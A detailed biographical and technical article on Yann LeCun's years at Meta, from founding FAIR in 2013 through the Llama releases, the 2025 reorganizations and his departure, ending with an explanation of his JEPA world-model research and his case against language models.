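# Yann LeCun at Meta, from the founding of FAIR in 2013 to his departure in 2025

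## Founding FAIR and the move to chief AI scientist, 2013–2021

Yann LeCun, a French-American computer scientist born near Paris in 1960, founded Facebook's artificial intelligence laboratory, FAIR, in December 2013. The name first stood for Facebook AI Research and later for Fundamental AI Research. LeCun directed FAIR until January 2018, then served as chief AI scientist of the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, until the end of 2025. He left to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, in Paris. AMI Labs works on world models, which are learned models that predict how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions. By then, Meta was focusing mainly on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text and underlie chatbots and most AI agents.

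### Before Facebook

LeCun made his reputation long before FAIR. He finished a doctorate in Paris in 1987, spent a year in Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, and in 1988 joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he developed the convolutional neural network. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs are correct. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so it can recognize a pattern anywhere in the image after learning it in one corner.

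Banks adopted the technique to read checks, but estimates of its share differ. New York University put it at about 20 percent of all US checks by the late 1990s, according to AFP's *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab (Update)* (2013), while LeCun gives an estimated 10 percent on *Yann LeCun's Home Page*.

Bell Labs lost much of its funding in a corporate shake-up, and in 2003 LeCun moved to New York University (NYU), where he later became founding director of the Center for Data Science. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. The three had given that name to neural networks with many layers while trying to revive interest in them.

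### The offer of 2013

That revival had quickly succeeded by 2013. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun recalled that within eighteen months of the first papers on deep learning for speech, practically every speech recognizer on a phone used a neural network. Convolutional networks spread through image recognition within months. Google had started a deep learning group, Google Brain, and bought DNNresearch, a start-up Hinton had formed with two of his students.

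Facebook was behind. It used simpler machine learning to rank its News Feed, though a few of its engineers were experimenting with convolutional networks, according to Columbia University's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato from Google Brain and then tried to recruit LeCun.

LeCun at first declined to join Facebook. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science soon after his appointment, he said that the company had called him and Bengio for advice on getting into deep learning, then asked whether LeCun would join. He replied that he was happy at NYU, did not want to leave New York, and was working on things he could not do in industry, such as computational neuroscience. He gave the company other people's names. Zuckerberg then talked to him by phone and later in person in California, and accepted that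 he would stay in New York and keep his NYU post part-time.

Over lunch in Paris twelve years later, LeCun told the Financial Times reporter Heikkilä about a dinner at Zuckerberg's house and his three conditions for joining (*Computer scientist Yann LeCun*): he would keep his job at NYU, he would not move to California, and the laboratory would make its results public. The 2013 interview confirms only the first two conditions.

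There is no strong reason to doubt the third. Within days of the appointment, LeCun told AFP, in *Facebook seeks to get smarter with big data*, that the laboratory would belong to the wider research community. But he also told The Next Web that he had "somewhat of a carte blanche" to organize the laboratory as he thought best, which would make openness his own policy as director. The difference has some practical importance, because a promise from Zuckerberg would at least have committed the man who controlled the company, while LeCun's own policy would be secure only as long as he had the authority to maintain it.

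LeCun announced the laboratory on his Facebook page on 9 December 2013. *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013) reproduces the post, which described a "long-term goal of bringing about major advances in Artificial Intelligence" and ended by saying that he was hiring. He started in January 2014. The laboratory had sites in London, New York and Menlo Park, California, where Facebook has its headquarters. The New York office was up the street from his university, NYU. He founded the laboratory with Zuckerberg, Rob Fergus, an NYU colleague, and Serkan Piantino, a Facebook engineer. Zuckerberg himself went to NeurIPS, the field's main conference, to recruit.

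Zuckerberg and LeCun described the lab's purpose a little differently. Zuckerberg had told investors in October that a working group was already using AI to make sense of everything people shared on Facebook. LeCun told AFP first about ranking the feed and choosing advertisements, then about matters "less directly connected", such as understanding language. He told NYU that he wanted to work on two problems, building intelligent machines and understanding human intelligence, and that machines as intelligent as people were far away.

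### Why FAIR published

LeCun took his model of management from Bell Labs. He described it to Manyika as hiring the best people, giving them the means to succeed, pointing them in a good direction and getting out of the way. FAIR published almost all of its research, which kept this freedom from becoming indulgence by exposing the work to impartial outside judgment. It also released most of its code, data sets and tools.

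Besides code, FAIR released open weights for some models, including its translation models. Open weights are a trained model's published parameters, which others can use to run and modify the model. Releasing them became a strategy for the whole company only with the Llama language models, from 2023.

LeCun's main argument for all this was that publishing guards against error. He told Manyika that an advance nobody publishes is not research "because you can fool yourself". He had seen ideas impress everyone as they rose through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories, because nobody had challenged or checked them. He said that peer review is imperfect and feels brutal, but that researchers who know they will face it use better methods.

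He also gives reasons that should appeal to a company. Good scientists will not join a laboratory that forbids them to discuss their work. A good idea may take twenty years to pay off commercially, so researchers need another way to measure their work in the meantime, and papers and citations provide one. Managers also find long-term research notoriously hard to judge. If a paper wins a conference award, or the whole industry uses a software package that the firm's own product groups have ignored, senior managers have an easy way to tell that the work deserves their attention.

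The hiring argument seems the best supported of these. Joelle Pineau, who joined in 2017 and later ran FAIR, wrote in Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023) that its openness was part of what first drew her there, though one would expect her to say so in an anniversary post. The argument that publishing helps catch errors is less decisive for a business, which could pay a second team to look for errors in the first team's results. LeCun himself accepts that publication is most useful for basic research and that a firm may reasonably keep its know-how private as the work gets closer to a product, so the policy depended on where the company drew that line.

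A separate group, Applied Machine Learning (AML), led by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, handled product work. It did not exist when LeCun arrived, and he told Communications of the ACM that he had pushed for its creation, having seen research and applied groups work well together before. FAIR could then pursue long-term questions while AML put machine learning techniques into photo tagging, translation and the News Feed. Both groups reported to Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer.

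The hand-over did not always succeed. In 2015 Facebook launched M, a text-based assistant. It was meant to draw on FAIR's dialogue research, which LeCun had described as the laboratory's biggest project, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?*. M relied on human workers behind the scenes and reached only a small group of users in California. Facebook closed it in January 2018.

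### What the laboratory made, and LeCun's part in it

PyTorch, a free software library for building and training neural networks, is the most widely used software to come out of FAIR in these years. Researchers write a network as ordinary Python code, and the library calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. According to Facebook's review of FAIR's first five years, a handful of FAIR researchers built PyTorch on Torch, an older open library. They announced it at the beginning of 2017. By the end of 2018 it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its users included the language-research project AllenNLP and an NYU professor working on early detection of disease, and Facebook ran it in products with billions of users.

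Analytics India Magazine wrote that LeCun "launched" PyTorch, which overstates his role if it means he built it. Facebook's review does not mention him in connection with PyTorch. He presumably contributed as a director, having set up a lab where a few researchers could spend their time on a tool and then give it away.

LeCun has a better, though indirect, claim to credit for FAIR's computer vision work. In November 2015, Schroepfer announced a FAIR system that separated the objects in a photograph 30 percent faster than earlier benchmarks, using a tenth of the training data (*New Milestones in Artificial Intelligence Research*, 2015). Its best-known successor, Mask R-CNN, finds each object and marks the pixels that belong to it. "CNN" stands for convolutional neural network, the architecture LeCun developed at Bell Labs. The Mask R-CNN paper won the best paper award at the 2017 International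 Conference on Computer Vision, and FAIR released the code in a package called Detectron. Facebook built on this line of work to describe photographs to blind users and detect objectionable content.

LeCun's connection to fastText, a 2016 tool for classifying text, is weaker still. He told Manyika that he "wasn't particularly interested" in language processing himself. FastText represents a word through its fragments, typically three or four characters long, so it can handle words that weren't in its training data. In some cases it cut training from several days to a few seconds. Facebook used it to classify text in 19 languages, and other researchers cited the original paper more than a thousand times.

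LeCun was interested in self-supervised learning, in which a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its own input, without human labels. By his account, he had spent at least ten years trying to predict what happens next in video, hoping that a system that could do so would learn how the world works, for example that it has three dimensions and that objects move independently. FAIR made self-supervised learning one of its priorities. Some of its researchers worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), invented in Montreal in 2014, in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. FAIR's papers from 2015 onwards helped to persuade other researchers that the method worked on realistic pictures, and a 2017 variant, the Wasserstein GAN, made training much more stable. LeCun had expected self-supervised learning to succeed with images and video,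 but it succeeded first, and far more easily, with text, which led to large language models. His own research turned towards world models from about 2016.

FAIR was small for the attention it got. In January 2018, Quartz reported roughly 100 staff in six locations, while Statt, in *Facebook AI chief Yann LeCun is stepping aside*, gave around 130 researchers for the same week. By July it had about 170 people, according to Vanian (2018), in *Facebook’s Pursuit of AI Smarts Leads It to Opening New Research Labs*. Because the January counts differ, some of the apparent growth may reflect differences between sources. By July the laboratory had also spread to Paris, Montreal, Tel Aviv, Seattle and Pittsburgh.

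LeCun chose sites close to universities and offered professors part-time posts at Facebook that let them keep their academic jobs, as he had arranged for himself. Jessica Hodgins, for example, ran the Pittsburgh laboratory while remaining at Carnegie Mellon. He did this partly out of self-interest, telling reporters that a company that emptied universities of their professors would "kill the pipeline" of students it hoped to hire.

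### The change of January 2018

On 23 January 2018 Quartz reported that LeCun was stepping down as head of FAIR. Facebook had hired Jérôme Pesenti for the new position of vice president of AI. Pesenti, a former IBM executive who had led development of its Watson system, took charge of both FAIR and AML and reported to Schroepfer. LeCun and Candela, who had each reported to Schroepfer, now reported to Pesenti.

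LeCun explained that the chief technology officer "no longer has the bandwidth" to supervise two AI groups when so much of Facebook had come to depend on them, and that one person had to oversee research, development and the connection with products. He had taken part in the search that led to Pesenti's hiring. He also said he was "quite happy" to hand over managing more than a hundred researchers, and nothing made public at the time suggests he was demoted against his will.

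As chief AI scientist, LeCun kept control of FAIR's research direction but gave up the day-to-day running of the laboratory. He did not oversee AML, which was to work more closely with FAIR under Pesenti on getting research into products. Sources disagree on whether the new job included speaking for the company. Quartz reported that he was giving up the role of AI evangelist, but Statt expected him to continue in it, and Analytics India Magazine listed external evangelism among his duties, along with scientific direction and AI strategy.

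The same magazine relayed a clarification, apparently from LeCun himself, that Pesenti was not replacing him as director of FAIR and that its management had already changed some months earlier. *Facebook hires the scientist who helped build IBM Watson*, Aiello's report for CNBC, cites a Facebook spokesman as saying that LeCun was leaving the director's post to become chief AI scientist. Either way, LeCun could still say what FAIR should work on, but the people doing that work and those who might turn it into products now reported to someone else.

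LeCun became chief AI scientist around January 2018, according to reports from that month, but some profiles wrongly give him the title from 2013. The company has contributed to the error. The heading of a May 2016 page calls him "Chief AI scientist" while the text calls him "our head of AI research", most likely because somebody updated the heading later (Facebook, 2016). Meta's 2023 anniversary post also uses the later title when describing his recruitment in 2013. In his farewell message, as relayed in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup*, LeCun counted five years as founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, though four and eight would be closer based on the 2018 reports.

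The new structure lasted for the next few years. In *Facebook as an AI company*, Pesenti told Turck that it consisted of a fundamental research team, "which is FAIR that Yann created", and an applied research team, and that LeCun was "still very involved". Pesenti's organization did most of Facebook's AI research, but more of the company's machine learning engineers worked in product teams outside the organization than within it.

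## Llama, Meta's reorganizations and the departure, 2022–2025

The structure that Pesenti described ended in June 2022. Andrew Bosworth, who had succeeded Schroepfer as chief technology officer, broke up the central AI organization because he thought it made building AI into products harder. He sent its applied teams to the product groups that used their work, and Pesenti left the company. FAIR, headed by Joelle Pineau, went to Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. LeCun remained chief AI scientist. FAIR kept its long-term mission but lost the applied group that LeCun had wanted alongside it.

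### Galactica and the first Llama

On 15 November 2022 Meta released an online demonstration of Galactica, a language model for science that could draft literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to write racist text and confidently worded nonsense, and Meta took the demonstration down after three days. LeCun complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

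OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later, and the public loved it even though it also invented facts. Meta's loss of nerve just before the market opened up seems only partly to explain the episode, because the two systems differed. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human judgments of its answers, a step Galactica lacked, and Meta had offered Galactica to scientists, for whom a made-up reference is an especially serious mistake.

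FAIR's next language model, Llama, did much better. Meta released it on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. A small team, mostly in Paris, had built it and shown that a fairly small model could match much larger ones if it was trained on enough text. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but somebody posted them online within about a week.

The Llama paper has fourteen authors, and LeCun is not among them. He has since tried to correct the impression that Llama was his. He discussed it in the Unsupervised Learning podcast episode *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), and according to the summary in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, he claimed "zero technical influence" on it. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports a weaker claim, that he had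 almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama was released. That leaves open whether he had some part in the first model, presumably as the senior scientist of the laboratory that made it.

### The GenAI unit and the open release of Llama 2

Three days after the release, Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, called GenAI. Ahmad Al-Dahle ran it and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. The group took over Llama, along with some of the people who had built it. Two of Llama's other developers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left Meta and co-founded Mistral AI in Paris that spring. In May 2025, Business Insider found only three of the Llama paper's fourteen authors still at Meta.

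FAIR thus lost its most successful model very soon after developing it. LeCun continued to credit the laboratory for later models. A slide that LeCun (2024) showed at Harvard lists open models from BlenderBot and Galactica to Llama 2 and Code Llama, with "FAIR" at the end of the list. This credit is generous for Llama 2, whose paper lists the GenAI unit as the authors' affiliation.

LeCun's influence on Llama 2 concerned its release. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, a report of his talk at VivaTech in June 2026, Meta's leaders debated every week whether to open the model, and he and Bosworth argued vehemently for doing so. Zuckerberg ended the debate by saying that Meta would open Llama 2 and asking how. LeCun's account favors him, though he credits Bosworth equally and says the decision was Zuckerberg's.

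Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use, so start-ups could build products on a capable model without paying OpenAI or training their own. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which is one reason "open weights" describes the release better than "open source", the term Meta and LeCun preferred.

In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR closer to the GenAI unit by transferring it from Reality Labs to Cox, so that research and product groups again had the same boss. LeCun also reported to Cox. The GenAI unit kept control of Llama, formerly FAIR's model. It built Llama 3, which Meta released that April, and then Llama 4. Pineau announced her departure on 1 April 2025 and left at the end of May.

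Rob Fergus, LeCun's NYU colleague and one of FAIR's founders, succeeded her. He had spent the previous five years as a research director at Google DeepMind, according to AIChief's *Meta Recruits Former DeepMind Director Robert Fergus to Head FAIR* (2025). His appointment suggests that Zuckerberg did not want to turn FAIR into a product team that spring.

### The Llama 4 benchmarks

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and announced a far larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. A few days later, Fortune (2025) pointed out that FAIR had not built them and called the laboratory "something of an orphan" inside Meta. Researchers complained that the release was rushed and that scores may have been inflated, and they thought Meta was falling behind open rivals such as China's DeepSeek.

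The argument about scores began with LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick, which ranked second at the time. In small print under its chart, Meta disclosed that an "experimental chat version" had earned the rating. Meta had tuned this variant for conversation, and it wrote long, friendly answers full of emojis. People who downloaded Maverick got a different variant, which ranked 32nd when LMArena put it to the vote. Meta had reported the standard model's results for tests of subjects such as coding and reasoning.

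LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and they changed their rules. Meta replied that it experiments with all sorts of variants. It had not exactly hidden the substitution, since the chart carried a note. But readers would reasonably assume that a score under Maverick's name was for the version available to them, and Meta must have known that.

An anonymous writer, posting in Chinese and claiming to have resigned from the GenAI unit, made a more serious accusation: that managers had proposed mixing questions from benchmark tests into the model's training data. Al-Dahle replied on X that this was "simply not true" and that Meta would never do it. He blamed the uneven quality users were seeing on services that had not yet set the models up properly.

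LeCun returned to the affair in a lunch interview with the Financial Times in January 2026. "Results were fudged a little bit," he said, explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reports. He thus conceded the complaint about variants, but his remarks don't support the charge that Meta trained on test questions. He had also said he had no real part in the later Llamas, so he was probably passing on what colleagues had told him.

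He said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole GenAI unit. Zuckerberg's own account partly supports this. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Zuckerberg said on a podcast in October 2026 that the company was "not happy with the trajectory" of Llama 4 and that he was ready to put together a new team. He was talking about the models' prospects, though, and Witman reports no comment from him about dishonest scores.

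### Wang and Meta Superintelligence Labs

That April, Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang for advice. Wang was the 28-year-old head of Scale AI, a company that labels data for training AI models. They talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. According to Witman, Wang recommended having a small team of exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch.

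In June Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49 percent non-voting stake and hired Wang. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had offered dozens of researchers seven- to nine-figure pay to join a planned superintelligence laboratory. It noted that FAIR had never claimed to pursue superintelligence and that LeCun avoided even the term "artificial general intelligence". Zuckerberg could have given the new task to FAIR, but its leading scientist rejected both the usual name for the goal and the usual approach to reaching it.

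On 30 June Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), with Wang as chief AI officer, and put FAIR inside it. LeCun, who had reported to Cox, now reported to Wang (Fortune, 2025). In July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, chief scientist of MSL. He said that LeCun's role had not changed and that LeCun would remain chief scientist of FAIR. LeCun's duties did stay the same, but Zhao, a much younger scientist, now set the research agenda for the division that included FAIR.

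MSL itself changed shape within two months. Huang, in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months*, reported in August that Meta would divide it into four groups:

- TBD Lab (the initials stand for "to be determined"), under Wang, would build the large language models.
- FAIR, under Fergus, would continue with long-term research.
- Products and applied research, under Nat Friedman, formerly chief executive of GitHub, would put models into consumer products.
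- MSL Infra, under Aparna Ramani, would run the computing infrastructure.

Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to "Accelerate" Push Toward Superintelligence* described FAIR's role as foundational projects and basic science, much as before. In his memo, Wang gave FAIR the additional role of an "innovation engine" whose ideas would go into TBD Lab's large training runs.

According to French Tech Journal, LeCun said at VivaTech that Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab as a bridge between FAIR and the Llama organization, and that FAIR had then been drawn into its short-term objectives. The memo, which TechYes quotes from a report in The Verge, instead describes the lab as "a small team focused on training and scaling large models". The two descriptions can be reconciled. If FAIR's ideas were to be used in TBD Lab's models, ideas that suited those models would count for more, and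 LeCun's own research was meant to replace such models.

Meta also tightened its control over what researchers could publish. The Decoder reported that FAIR's staff saw this as a limit on their academic freedom. The change was serious for LeCun, who had made publication the laboratory's rule. Insiders told reporters that he had considered leaving as early as mid-2025.

In October, two months after a reorganization without layoffs, Meta cut around 600 of the several thousand jobs in MSL. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams but spared the fourth group, TBD Lab, which had "a few dozen" people. Wang said that smaller teams would make decisions faster and give each person more responsibility, as he had argued in his April memo.

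### The departure

The Financial Times reported on 11 November 2025 that LeCun was planning to leave and start a company. He confirmed this on 19 November in a post reported by The Decoder. He said he would stay until the end of the year, then continue his research on world models with colleagues from FAIR, NYU and elsewhere. He called creating FAIR his proudest non-technical achievement. He thanked Zuckerberg, Bosworth, Cox and Schroepfer for their support; the list does not include Wang.

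According to the post, Meta would be a partner of the new company, AMI Labs, with details to follow. At a conference in Paris in early December, LeCun said that the partnership would not include an investment from Meta. Meta also did not get to direct the research. The two had only an understanding that they would work together, which probably suited both because Meta could say it still supported the work and LeCun could raise money elsewhere without appearing to have been forced out.

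The only reason he gave in the post for leaving was that the technology would have uses in many industries outside Meta's business. The explanation was polite but had substance, because Meta sells advertising and some consumer hardware, and a system that predicts how machinery will behave would be worth more to a manufacturer than to Meta.

He was blunter elsewhere. On 15 December, while Meta still employed him, The Information Bottleneck's *Yann LeCun* (2025) quoted him calling the usual plan for reaching superintelligence by scaling up language models "complete bullshit". In the January interview he said that staying had become "politically difficult", meaning within the company. The Decoder reports that he described Meta's new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled" and suspected that people there, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop calling language models a dead end.

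He also called Wang "young" and "inexperienced" and said Wang did not know what attracts or repels a researcher, though he granted that Wang learns fast and knows what he does not know. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*, exaggerates in saying he warned that Wang would set off an exodus. His prediction that more people would leave followed his remark about Zuckerberg sidelining the GenAI unit.

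LeCun also struggled to get funds for basic research while Meta spent billions on new projects and star recruits, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarized by The Decoder. The same article mentions that LeCun criticized the Trump administration, while Zuckerberg supported parts of its economic policy. This may have strained their relationship, but nothing LeCun has said suggests that politics was the deciding reason he left.

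Meta has never really answered LeCun's complaint about how money was divided within MSL. TechYes quotes Wang as insisting in August that the company was "only investing more and more" in MSL, which was true of the division as a whole but did not address how the money was split. Zuckerberg's explanation on the podcast was about Llama 4 and the need for better people, and LeCun's research had little to do with either. The two sides hardly contradict each other on the facts. Zuckerberg wanted a competitive language model quickly, while LeCun thought language models were the wrong goal and had lost the position from which he could protect people who agreed with him.

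LeCun's later account, at VivaTech, was milder than his January interview. He said that Zuckerberg and Bosworth had backed his world-model research and that he was still on good terms with both men. He said he had decided to leave because FAIR was being absorbed into short-term goals and there was talk of restricting publication. Other reporting supports his account of the publication issue, so that seems the safest of his reasons to accept. The October cuts, which spared TBD Lab, are at least consistent with his complaint about short-term goals. LeCun is the only source for the claim that colleagues wanted him quiet.

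### Meta after LeCun

FAIR survived as one of the four groups in MSL, but Meta's focus was elsewhere. In June 2026 Meta hired Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor of computer security, as a vice president of AI research. She was hardly LeCun's successor, though Chow (2026) makes her sound like one in *Meta’s new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*. According to *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, she reports to Friedman and brought a team from her own start-up to strengthen the security of Meta's AI agents.

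Zuckerberg meanwhile put far more money into Wang's plan. Meta expected capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Witman reports that Wang recalled the chief financial officer, Susan Li, taking him aside many times at a gathering in late 2025 to warn him that the next model "has to work".

That model belonged to a new family called Muse. Meta released the first Muse model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept its weights private. Zuckerberg said on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that Meta trains these models end to end to be good personal agents, which carry out tasks for their users. The Muse app came out in September and reached 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch, one of TBD Lab's best-paid researchers, had put off leaving until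 after the launch.

Albergotti calls Muse a family of open source models, which was mostly wrong when he wrote it. The only Muse model Meta had opened by then was Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers with 30 billion parameters, which it opened in August. In October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta thus returned to open weights for some models after LeCun left, but kept its best ones closed. People at VivaTech that June had good reason to think it had abandoned open weights.

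The best of these are Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which Meta introduced on 12 October 2026. Witman notes that Muse Wonder is the first of the new laboratory's models that Meta calls frontier-class. Muse Spark had already placed in the top five on the benchmarks of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so Wang's rebuilding had put Meta back among the leading developers in about a year. These results do not settle LeCun's dispute with Meta, because he accepts that language models are useful and denies only that they lead to human-level intelligence.

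## World models: the research he pursued at Meta and took to AMI Labs

LeCun had started working on an alternative to language models well before they became Meta's main concern. In a December 2016 keynote at NIPS (now NeurIPS), he compared intelligence to a cake. What he later called self-supervised learning was the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and learning from occasional rewards was the cherry. He argued that prediction would give a machine something like common sense and let it plan.

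In June 2022 he turned this into a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper without experiments. The design combines a world model with five other modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world. A cost module scores the states that the world model predicts, and an actor searches for the actions with the lowest cost. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. He later called the design objective-driven AI, partly because engineers could write safety constraints into the costs.

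He also wanted several world models stacked in levels. Lower levels would make detailed predictions a moment ahead, and higher levels would predict further ahead in less detail. For example, someone planning a trip from New York to Paris thinks about getting to the airport and leaves the muscle movements for later. Nobody has built the whole design, and the paper leaves open how the configurator would learn to break a task into parts. Research since then has mostly focused on the world model.

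### How a JEPA learns

It is hard to train a world model by the obvious method, which is to have it predict the next frame of a video. Prediction works for text because a model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody knows how to do that for all possible video frames. When a camera pans across a room, the model cannot predict what will come into view, so it averages the possibilities into a blur, as LeCun explained in a July 2026 talk reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

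His answer is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the missing input. In his conversation with Manyika, he compared it to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without using the positions of its molecules. LeCun and Manyika give this as an example of how science works generally.

Take x, the visible part of a video, and y, a hidden part. One encoder, f, turns x into a list of numbers, and a second, g, does the same for y. A predictor, P, estimates g(y) from f(x), using some extra information z, such as the position of the hidden part or the action a robot has just taken. The error is the distance between the estimate and the actual representation:

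D(x, y) = ‖P(f(x), z) − g(y)‖

Training makes D small for parts that belong together. The encoders learn along with the predictor, so they can drop unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

This freedom creates the main difficulty, which researchers call collapse. If both encoders and the predictor output the same constant c for every input, D is zero for every pair. The training score is then perfect, even though the representation contains no information.

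Contrastive training keeps a model from producing the same output for every input. It adds mismatched pairs, such as parts of two unrelated videos, and trains the model to push their representations apart. A constant output would put these pairs at distance zero, so training penalizes it. LeCun objects that the number of mismatched examples needed grows very quickly with the size of the representation.

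*VICReg* (2021), by Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, does without mismatched pairs. It compares z and z′, the representations of two altered versions of one image, and minimizes

λ·s(z, z′) + μ·[v(z) + v(z′)] + ν·[c(z) + c(z′)]

where λ, μ and ν are weights that the researcher chooses. The first term, s, is the squared distance between the two representations. The second, v, penalizes any coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch of images falls below 1, so a constant output incurs close to the maximum penalty. A network could still cheat by copying one varying number into every coordinate. The third term, c, stops that by penalizing correlations between coordinates.

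In *LeJEPA* (2025), published the month LeCun announced his departure, Balestriero and LeCun replaced these terms with a single regularizer, SIGReg. It projects a batch of representations onto many random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. A constant output projects to a single point in every direction, so it scores badly. The method has one weight to tune, and training was stable even for a model with 1.8 billion parameters. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) examined a small JEPA trained without SIGReg and found that its representations contained no information about a simulated block-pushing task, as expected if they had collapsed.

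### V-JEPA 2 and the robot arms

FAIR first tried the design on still images. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) introduced I-JEPA, which predicts representations of missing regions of a picture. Earlier methods had relied on researchers to choose alterations, such as color changes, that the model should learn to ignore. V-JEPA extended the design to video in 2024, and V-JEPA 2 followed in June 2025, the month Zuckerberg put FAIR under Wang.

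In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, trained the model on 22 million videos, mostly from YouTube and totaling more than a million hours, plus a million still images. To avoid collapse, they used an older method than SIGReg, in which the second encoder's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's and training does not correct them directly. This works in practice, though the formula does not rule out collapse.

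Training on video alone doesn't teach a model what its own actions will do. The team therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, with the arm's movements as extra input. They called the result V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned". The recordings included no rewards and no labels marking whether the robot had succeeded.

They then ran it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. They gave the robot a picture of the goal. At each step, the program tried 800 possible movements in the world model, compared each predicted representation with that of the goal picture, and sampled new movements around the best ones, for ten rounds. The arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new picture, and the search began again.

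The comparison was with Octo, a model that learns to copy recorded actions, which the team had also trained on recordings from the same collection. The success rates are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
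| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The team also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, as a world model in one laboratory. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task. These results are decent evidence for LeCun's claim that a planner should not have to generate every pixel.

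It is much weaker evidence for a general-purpose robot. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until one worked, and for pick-and-place they supplied two pictures of intermediate steps, so the robot had less to plan itself. They also report that predictions get less accurate the further ahead the model runs, because each one builds on the last, a criticism LeCun has long made of language models.

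### The case against language models

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun expressed that complaint as a formula. Suppose each token (a word or piece of a word) has a probability e of introducing an error that later tokens cannot correct. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never correct.

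The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, often notice a mistake and go back. If a model repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the rate of unrepaired errors falls to one in 100,000 tokens, and the 10,000-token answer comes out right about 90 percent of the time. How well models repair their own errors has to be measured and can't be derived from the formula.

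His second objection is that a language model does not plan by predicting consequences. A person can imagine an action, predict the result and choose a different action, even in an unfamiliar situation. LeCun told Manyika that there is "no search in a pure LLM". He acknowledged that some systems generate many candidate answers and use another network to pick the best, but he does not count those as pure LLMs. He is probably right on that definition, though it excludes much of what companies now sell as LLMs. He added that developers fine-tune models on common questions but can never cover all the rare ones, so a system that seemed brilliant can suddenly look stupid.

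The third objection is that text provides too little information. A large language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. LeCun estimates that a child's optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. At that rate, the same amount of data would arrive in about 14,000 hours, which a child who is awake for ten hours a day reaches shortly before turning four.

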